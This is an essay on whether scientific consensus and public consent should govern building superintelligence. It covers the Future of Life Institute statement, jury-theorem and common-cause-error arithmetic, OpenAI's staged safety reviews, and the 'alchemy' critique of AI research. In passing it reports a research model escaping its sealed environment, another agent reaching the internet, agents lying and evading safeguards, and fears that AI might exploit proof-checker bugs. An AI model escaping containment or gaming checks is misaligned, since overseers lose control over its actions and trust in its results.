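# Who should decide whether to build transformative AI: scientific consensus, public consent, and the lessons of past expert errors

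## What is being decided, and what are the two conditions?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, released an open letter called the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which many leading AI companies have named as a goal for the coming decade.

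More than 800 people had signed by the day of release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's website showed 134,015 signatures. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside people who seldom sign the same statements: the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, two evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

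Max Tegmark, the institute's president, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he offered the statement to the chief executives of all the US "frontier" companies, those that build the most capable models, and that none of them signed. He adds that someone at a top company would have signed but feared for his career. The post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urges the executives to reconsider, pointing out that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all said in public that they would slow down if they could, or wished for more time.

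Two earlier letters are easily confused with this one. In March 2023 the same institute called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 letter sets no dates and does not restrict ordinary AI development. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not commit signatories to stopping any work, so Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman could all sign it.

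Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed the one-sentence statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, reports that Soares would have written a different statement but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", the habit of allies falling out over details. Mowshowitz doesn't list the changes Soares had in mind, but Soares's other public positions suggest a stricter text. A month before the statement came out, he argued in Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) for an international ban on research toward superintelligence, which goes further than a ban on developing it. When employees of AI companies published a milder letter in July 2026,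 he went through it clause by clause, objecting to nearly every softening phrase. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse would not open by praising the commutes it might bring.

The LessWrong post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, written about a different ban statement, makes a general case for signing anyway. It argues that each expert probably prefers a different wording, and that the public learns more from one rough sentence signed by many people than from many careful sentences with one signature each. But it acknowledges that someone who agrees with the core of a statement but thinks it misdescribes their view has a good reason not to sign.

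### The terms

The statement comes with a definition of only one term, superintelligence, and that definition is inconsistent. It covers AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the institute's announcement the threshold is "most." Many systems could meet the announcement's threshold without meeting the statement's.

*Transformative AI* is a broader term, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A system that did most office work only as well as an average employee might have that effect without being superintelligent, and the prohibition would not cover it. The question of who should decide arises for both kinds of system, but it is harder to ask about transformative AI because a society can go through an industrial revolution without anyone really deciding that it should.

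*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend, including in situations the makers never tested. Much of what "safely and controllably" means in the statement depends on it. But an aligned system does what its makers want, and other people may want something else. *The perpetual technological cage*, a short essay by a signatory, assumes that the companies solve alignment and argues that the country that then owns superintelligence would stop every other country from building it, by force if necessary, and so would hold a monopoly on invention.

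*Scientific consensus* is the agreement of nearly all qualified researchers on a claim, reached after open criticism. A bare majority in a survey is not enough, and neither is unanimity inside one company. *Public buy-in* is broad and informed acceptance of a project by the people it will affect. Superintelligence would affect people everywhere, so a poll of Americans, like the one the institute released with the statement, cannot measure public buy-in for it.

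Tegmark says the institute deliberately left open how broad the scientific consensus and how strong the public consent must be. In his view, a society first agrees that it wants a law, and legislators and experts then work out the exact wording, as he says happened with laws against child pornography. Critics answer that no wording would make this demand workable.

The phrase "not lifted before" makes each condition necessary, but nothing in the text requires a government to lift the ban once both are met. If people can't agree, the ban stays, so the burden of proof lies on those who want to build. The *two-condition test* is the rule that people may build superintelligence only when there is both scientific consensus on its safety and public buy-in.

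### Three questions in one

Arguments about the test tend to run together three different questions.

The size of the risk is a question of fact about the future, and evidence can change our estimates of it. Soares describes experts as currently split between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%.

How much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit? No experiment will answer that. A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the probability that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Let *G* be the gain if it goes well and *L* the loss if it goes badly, both compared with not building it. On the simplest reckoning, building is worthwhile when

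(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Someone who thinks the loss would be nine times as bad as the gain would be good can accept a risk of up to 1 in 10. Someone who puts the ratio at 999 can accept 1 in 1,000. If every researcher agreed that *p* is 2%, the first person would favor building and the second would oppose it, though neither would have made a mistake about AI. They may differ because one of them has a disease that AI might cure, because one cares more about generations not yet born, or because they live in different places. *The perpetual technological cage* says some risk might be acceptable if superintelligence were to benefit all humanity, but expects the danger to fall on everyone and the benefits to go to the United States, China or both. In that case, *L* is about the same for a Kenyan and a Californian, but *G* is larger for the Californian.

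The word "safely" in the statement involves both a factual estimate and a value judgment. Researchers who certify a project as safe are estimating *p* and judging that the estimate is low enough. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. With most dangerous things, he writes, people reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because not having them also has downsides. If that is right, the first condition includes a value judgment that scientists have no special training to make.

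The remaining question is who has the authority to settle the other two, that is, whose estimate and whose threshold should count. Although *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* encourages experts to speak up, it says they can assess a technical situation but "don't have the authority to time a pause" and will never gain it, even after a catastrophe.

It is easy to confuse technical questions with questions about values. A laboratory head who calls the risk worth taking is giving an opinion about values while speaking as a technical expert. Tegmark told the press both that Americans do not want a race to superintelligence and that experts want to ban it. These are different kinds of reason, and each would carry weight even if the other did not hold.

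### Four possible rules

There are four main candidate rules for who should decide whether to build transformative AI. Those that give experts or the public a vote produce the same answer whenever the two groups agree, so the cases worth examining are those where they disagree.

| Who decides | Experts approve, public refuses | Public approves, experts refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | Build | Do not build |
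| The public alone | Do not build | Build |
| Both must agree | Do not build | Do not build |
| Developers and governments, without either | Up to them | Up to them |

Letting experts decide is normal in medicine. Tegmark points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which does not let a company release a new drug until it has gone through clinical trials and independent experts have approved it as safe. The public does not vote on the drug. In AI, Hassabis comes closest to advocating this approach. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in July he proposed a standards body, launched with the US government's help, that would develop benchmarks for AI risk. This falls short of giving experts the final decision, because someone else may make the decision that the benchmarks inform.

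Jason Wolfe of OpenAI comes closest to arguing that the public should decide. He wrote in July 2026 that he strongly agreed with his employer's stated position that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should set the pace of progress. He wants more openness about training and risks first, because he thinks voters and policymakers cannot decide about things they have no information on. Under such a rule, experts would advise but have no veto. Wolfe does not say what should happen if voters wanted to go ahead and scientists were frightened.

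Bengio defends requiring both conditions. In his comment on the statement, he wrote that "we must scientifically determine how to design" systems incapable of harming people, and that the public needs "a much stronger say" in decisions about the collective future.

Few people argue outright that developers and governments should decide without a consensus and without the public. People usually defend this position by objecting to the alternatives. The policy writer Dean Ball called the 2025 statement counterproductive, and Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the criticism. As Mowshowitz tells it, Ball thought that only a world body with essentially unchecked power could enforce such a ban, considered that worse than the danger the ban was meant to prevent, and preferred practical, incremental work. Mowshowitz replied that Ball's approach leaves companies free to build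 superintelligence as soon as they can, which "does not feel like a nice policy to sign" either. Ball has since joined OpenAI. In July 2026 he signed the employees' letter, saying that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

### Who decides now

As of December 2026, developers and governments decide whether to build transformative AI, and developers are responsible for most of the steps. OpenAI describes its own procedure in some detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. An article in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, explains what happens between these stages.

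During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an environment sealed off from the internet, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before employees can use the model for daily work, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily monitors can follow its actions, partly by replaying records of past programming sessions. OpenAI considers employee use a big change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, the internal chat system and the company's source code. Release to customers requires more evaluations and a public report of the results. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

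The decisions at each stage stay inside the organisation. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. A safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, monitors this process and can halt a release. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), which tracks OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

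OpenAI has sometimes paused its work. In July 2026 one of its research models broke out of its sealed environment and into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its newest model for two weeks. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after another agent had reached the internet. Internal review can therefore stop training, but in these cases it did so after containment had failed, and people who work for the company decided when to resume.

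OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduces teams from four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, who independently evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. But a few invited teams do not amount to a scientific consensus, and OpenAI does not ask the public at any stage. OpenAI also acknowledges that the evidence is still far from where it needs to be. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it describes safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power rely on, as an "aspirational north star" for AI.

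Governments put some legal duties on AI developers. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Neither law requires a company to wait for a scientific consensus, or for anyone's consent, before it trains a more capable model.

Competition narrows the choice further. By the summer of 2026, the leading laboratories were coming to think that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that none of them could slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for himself and all end up worse off. The employees' letter of that July, "Pacing the Frontier", came out of this situation. Its 1,224 initial signatories asked the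 US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Amodei, who had not signed the 2025 statement, signed this one. The letter does not specify who would decide when to use the tools.

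## What does it prove when experts agree?

Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models judge whether the next one is safe enough. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for broad scientific consensus instead. How much better that would be depends on why the scientists agree. They may each have examined good evidence and reached the same answer, or they may have learned it from the same mistaken textbook or work for companies that profit from it.

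### Why agreement counts at all

The classic argument for trusting the majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every judge has the same chance, above one half, of picking it. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

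If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, then on average 101 × 0.6 = 60.6 of them will be right. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from that average, is √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer judges are right. That is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

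Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There is a correct answer to how large a risk is, but whether the risk is worth taking depends on value judgments, and philosophers disagree about whether those can be correct. The theorem therefore gives much weaker support for deferring to experts on whether to take a risk than on how large it is.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

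In practice, experts' errors are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they heard the same lying witness, learned the same method or sat in the same noisy room. A *common-cause error* is a mistake that many experts make because they share data, training, methods or incentives.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that all 101 judges rely on the same misleading source, and that in that case each is right only 40% of the time. By symmetry, their majority is then right about 2% of the time. In the other 80% of cases it is right 98% of the time, as before. Altogether the chance of a correct majority is

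0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.784 + 0.004 ≈ 0.79.

As the number of judges grows, the 0.98 approaches 1 and the 0.02 approaches 0, so the majority's chance of being right approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 20% chance of a shared misleading source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | just under 80% |

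An outsider could easily miss the problem. Someone who knew that each judge is right 56% of the time overall, and assumed the judges were independent, would calculate that a majority of 1,001 judges would be right 99.99% of the time. The vote count wouldn't reveal the mistake. With 101 judges, a typical result is 61 to 40, whether the source is good and the majority is right or the source is misleading and the majority is wrong.

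The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result. As a group grows, its chance of being right rises towards a limit, which is the probability that the shared evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way.

Making shared error less likely raises the ceiling on the majority's accuracy. Halving the chance of a misleading source, to 10%, raises the ceiling to 90%. Using a variety of sources can have the same effect, even if nobody in the group becomes any cleverer. If a very large group is divided into three equal parts, each with its own source, and each source has a separate 20% chance of being misleading, the overall majority is right whenever at least two sources are good. The probability of that is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%.

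The same model makes near-unanimity look suspicious. Independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would vote 96 to 5 less than once in a trillion trials. When 95% of a profession agrees, either its members are individually right far more than 60% of the time, or something is influencing them in the same direction, which might be overwhelming evidence or fashion.

### How an outsider can tell

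In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman, a philosopher of knowledge, asks how a layperson who can't follow the technical argument should judge between two experts who contradict each other. He suggests looking at five things: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, what people who assess expertise think of them (as shown by degrees and prizes, for example), what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

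Goldman restricts the second test by counting an additional person's agreement only if that person had some chance of noticing a mistake. A disciple who would believe whatever his teacher said, true or false, adds nothing to the teacher's testimony. Goldman also argues that judging an expert's past success doesn't always require expertise. For example, a layperson who can't calculate when an eclipse will occur can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

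Several of the tests give weak results when applied to AI. Many of the best-informed researchers hold shares in the companies they assess, and nobody has a track record of predicting what superintelligences do. That leaves the arguments, and *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the companion website to Soares's book, recommends evaluating them directly. It treats the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature technical field. Readers who lack the training to judge the arguments still face Goldman's original problem of deciding which experts to trust.

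Boaz Miller's *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) considers cases in which experts already agree. Researchers may agree because they have a common enemy or share a prejudice, so Miller, a philosopher, says we should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions. The researchers must use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim, since otherwise they may agree only in words. Several different lines of evidence must seem to support the claim. And the researchers must be socially varied, so that no single interest or background explains their agreement.

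The requirement that experts mean the same thing is harder to meet than it looks. Two researchers can both call a system "safe" when one means that it obeys its operator and the other means that no operator could use it to do great harm. If they both signed a statement that the system is safe, they would not have reached a consensus.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on the community that produced an agreement than on the features of the agreement itself. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she argues that results are made reliable by a community of varied people who keep criticizing one another's claims and give up those that fail, not by a single scientific method or the honesty of individual scientists. By that standard, it matters a good deal that a few companies hold the most capable AI models, because a critic at a university can read a company's report on such a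 model but usually can't repeat the experiment.

### The 95% rule

None of these accounts includes a threshold for how much agreement is enough. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, sets it at 95% or more of the relevant scientists, who must be willing to state the claim without hedging and to call it an "established fact" if asked. The scientific community must also be large and have substantially diverse perspectives. Vickers argues that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned, although scientists have had plenty of opportunity to overturn one.

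This responds to the *pessimistic induction*, the argument that present theories will probably prove false because many accepted theories of the past did. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers concedes that scientists have abandoned many ideas, such as the belief that the shape of a skull reveals mental strengths. His claim holds only if every such idea lacked enough agreement or diversity.

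That is hard to check, because nobody polled the geologists of 1900. A historian can read their journals, but people who doubted an idea may have kept quiet or failed to get published, and textbooks tend to make a field look more united than it was. The check can also become circular, because a historian who knows that an idea collapsed may decide in hindsight that the community was too narrow or the agreement not quite solid. To avoid this, someone would have to score old consensuses for agreement and diversity without knowing which of them survived.

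Even a perfect record would not rule out occasional failures. If historians examined 300 independent cases of expert agreement and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, 300 cases would include no failures about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Nicola Mößner argues in a review of the book, *Science evaluation and future-proof science* (2023), that the diversity condition is vague. Vickers keeps returning to nationality and gender, but people of different nationalities may have had the same training and think alike. Universities did not admit women until around the end of the nineteenth century, so the condition seems to imply that science could not have established any facts before then. Mößner also wonders whether adding perspectives might at some point make agreement impossible.

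As a rule of thumb for laypeople, Vickers suggests that serious debate is easy to find in a field's journals and conferences when fewer than 95% of its experts agree, and that opposition is very hard to find when more than 95% do. Mößner replies that an outsider doesn't know which journals and conferences matter, and that measures of scholarly standing mislead. On the h-index, which is based on a researcher's publications and citations, Stephen Hawking scores 76 and the Nobel laureate Peter Higgs scores 9. A growing number of papers isn't a sign of more scrutiny either if researchers split one result into several articles to raise their scores.

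In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Vickers relies on expert agreement, an indirect form of evidence, because the direct kind is so hard for outsiders to read. For instance, when a theory correctly predicts something new, he argues that this shows only that the theory is at least partly true. Scientists often learn much later which of its assumptions produced the prediction.

Vickers's rule survives these objections as a guide to old and heavily tested claims, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. It is much less help with the claim in the statement, that superintelligence "will be done safely", because that is a prediction about a machine nobody has built. Vickers sets a high bar even for claims about the past. He thinks the asteroid explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction is becoming future-proof but is not yet.

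### Why consensus comes late

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, compares science to a court in *Science and speculation* (1 May 2026), an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence. A judge excludes rumors about the defendant, even though a rumor is some evidence, because a system that admitted rumors would convict more innocent people. Science has similar rules about what it admits, and they make it slower to reach conclusions than a perfect reasoner or some individual scientists. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the carbon dioxide people release would warm the planet. Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later, and the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990.

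Interested parties can lengthen the wait for expert agreement. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence about smoking rather than fight the existing evidence directly. He thinks the AI industry, by contrast, draws attention to future dangers rather than casting doubt on present ones.

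The burden of proof determines who gains when scientific consensus comes late. Emissions were legal until someone showed they did harm, so each decade of scientific caution allowed another decade of emissions. Under the two-condition test, delay would prolong the ban instead. Opponents of the technology could then use the cigarette makers' tactic of asking for more research indefinitely.

AI changes so fast that by the time a careful study appears, it may describe tools that people no longer use. Cotra describes a randomized trial in which METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down slightly. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

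Cotra still wants governments to wait for science, because she expects looser standards to produce vaccine bans sooner than good AI rules. She doubts that the evidence on AI risk will ever be as solid as that on tobacco, but she hopes for enough agreement to support serious technical standards. Researchers can now study thousands of public cases of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, and consensus might form "at the speed of AI." Scientists did agree within months that a new coronavirus caused COVID-19, but they had patients to examine and a virus to sequence, and no one can examine a superintelligence yet. Researchers could quickly agree that present models misbehave without getting any closer to agreeing that a superintelligence will not.

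### Estimates without a method

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on experts' best guesses when consensus is slow to form. They think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to those people, and that a forecaster has only three ways to justify one.

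One way to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. Another is to calculate from a theory. That works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. No comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. A high estimate among the experts was at least a hundred times a low one among the forecasters. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

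Forecasters' good records on other questions don't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help either if the forecasters share a bias, which is another case of common-cause error. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such a bias inflates the estimates, since people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. But an engineer whose shares would fall if regulators stepped in has a reason to estimate too low.

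Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also hold up if the risk is high. The essay addresses this in a footnote that puts the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict freedom, whereas the statement puts it on those who want to build. Their critique of the numbers doesn't settle who should bear that burden, but it does count against anyone who would satisfy the two-condition test by announcing a low probability, because an estimate of 0.01% needs a method behind it as much as an estimate of 10% does.

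### A field with a decisive check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

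No one had read the whole proof by then. The certificate was based on four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Then several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the logic.

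The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks without errors and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat them. His guide to the proof for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was still a working draft. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them. Mathematicians had good reason to agree that the result was true well before they understood why.

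Lean's developers had planned for errors with a common cause. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that Lean users run several independent proof checkers in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. In 2026 AI models got very good at finding such bugs, and people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Joachim Breitner therefore built a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

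A computer cannot tell people whether they asked the right question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. The two-line version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

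### What could check a claim of safety?

A formal proof of safety would be the closest match, but the right theorem would be much harder to state than in mathematics. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone proved it. To prove that a superintelligence will not cause a catastrophe, someone would first have to define a catastrophe and describe mathematically the world in which the system will act, including the people who will use it. If the description left something out, the system might be dangerous even though the proof was valid. Narrower claims are more promising. Engineers might prove that the software around a model gives it no route to the internet, provided the hardware works as described. OpenAI's accident of July 2026, when a research model escaped its sealed environment, shows that such a claim would be worth proving.

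Before training a model, researchers could also publish predictions about how it will behave, which outsiders could then check, as with Goldman's eclipse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this sort, about test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record. A run of successes would be evidence that researchers understand their models. It would be weaker evidence about superintelligence, which by definition lies beyond anything on which researchers have tested their predictions, and where a failed prediction could itself be catastrophic.

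A safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI calls its north star, could at least make the claim explicit. Critics could then see which steps rest on proof, which on tests and which on judgment. Rival teams with different methods and funders could challenge the weakest steps, much as independent checkers recheck a Lean proof.

Such work matters because the chance that experts are wrong can easily add more risk than they report. Suppose a consensus puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 20% chance that it rests on a shared mistake and the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2%, which is twenty times the consensus estimate. More signatures from the same community would not change that. If independent checks cut the chance of a shared mistake to 1%, the overall risk would fall to about 0.2%.

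## Is AI research closer to alchemy than to a mature science?

Independent checks help only if the checkers know what to look for. Critics have doubted for sixty years that AI researchers do, and several have compared the field to alchemy, the old attempt to turn lead into gold. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the comparison in 1965 to argue that AI was failing. The computer scientist Ali Rahimi made it in 2017, when machine learning plainly worked, to complain that nobody knew why it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares made it in 2025 to argue that if people succeed in building superintelligence with so little understanding, everyone will die.

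### Dreyfus and the early successes

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It reached him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. Dreyfus's evaluation was so pessimistic that Newell and Simon attacked it vigorously (Brey, 2001).

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) starts from Simon's 1957 predictions that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Dreyfus pointed out that Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A leading scientist had praised a geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus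 traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Dreyfus considered automatic translation the field's clearest failure, after five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it.

Dreyfus saw the same pattern everywhere, a dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, so several centuries of failing to turn lead into gold did not discourage them. Dreyfus took a passage in which two AI researchers said that nobody had proved their goal impossible, and rewrote it as the boast of a fifteenth-century alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone. He also compared progress in AI to a man getting closer to the moon by climbing a tree. People eventually made gold from lead, but only after they gave up on chemical methods and learned to work on the atomic nucleus.

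Dreyfus was right that early success doesn't show that a goal is within reach, but wrong about what computers could not do. He thought that digital computers could not cope with everyday language, because people understand it by sensing what is relevant without listing the possibilities. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied that Dreyfus kept mistaking the failure of one method for the failure of all methods. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert also asked whether a computer a thousand or a million times as large might do better, a question that proved important. He reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus. Simon's predictions about chess and mathematics came true several decades late.

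In the passage of his paper that has held up best, Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition would need a computer whose individual parts did not carry out simple, easily described functions. Modern neural networks fit that description, although they run on ordinary digital chips. Their design made it possible for computers to handle language, but it also means that an engineer cannot look at one part of the network and say what it is for.

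### Rahimi, LeCun and the steam engine

In December 2017 Rahimi, then at Google, and Ben Recht of Berkeley received a test-of-time prize for an earlier paper at the field's main conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He credited alchemists with metallurgy, textile dyes and glassmaking, but noted that they had also spread a belief in leeches. He objected that machine learning researchers relied on tricks that worked for reasons they could not explain, at a time when their systems were moving into health care and public debate.

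A small example is the learning rate, which sets how much a model is adjusted after each mistake. François Chollet, then also at Google, said researchers adopted pet methods for tuning it without understanding why one was better than another. MindBlog (2018), which reproduces part of a news report on the dispute, also lists some of Rahimi's remedies, including the ablation study, in which researchers delete parts of a system one at a time to find out what each does.

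Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that engineers usually build things before theorists can explain them, citing the telescope, which came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. He said that criticizing researchers for this was like blaming James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the physicist who later explained how heat engines work. LeCun thought that demanding theory first did harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would converge on a good solution, even though in practice it did.

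Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that "alchemical approaches are important" because they fix immediate problems. He wanted simple experiments and theorems to teach newcomers what people like LeCun knew by intuition.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, rejected LeCun's account of this history. He told VentureBeat that earlier engineers had built on natural science and knew the basic forces at work, so they could design a dam for a stream or a large river. His description is fair for dams but doesn't fit early steam engines well. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, decades before Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and engineers in that period learned from boiler explosions.

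LeCun's defense works best when people can tell whether a machine works by running it, as with an engine that pumps water out of a mine. Safety against an intelligent opponent is harder to observe, as the history of codes shows. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's work in the 1970s, to alchemy. Old ciphers let the right person read the message, but the sender often found out too late that an enemy could read it too. Cryptography did mature, with precise definitions of security and proofs that depend on stated assumptions, but it had centuries of broken ciphers to learn from.

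### The argument from immaturity

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI researchers will not get those centuries. They call the eleventh chapter of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "An Alchemy, Not a Science". *Resources for Chapter 11*, on the book's website, lists the chapter's topics, including how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligence and whether AI could do the job for them.

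1. The builders of the first superintelligence must align it on the first real attempt, because a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.
2. A field in its infancy does not get something this difficult right on the first attempt. Engineering matures by trial and error.
3. AI alignment is a field in its infancy.
4. Therefore, people who build a superintelligence with present knowledge will fail, and nobody should try.

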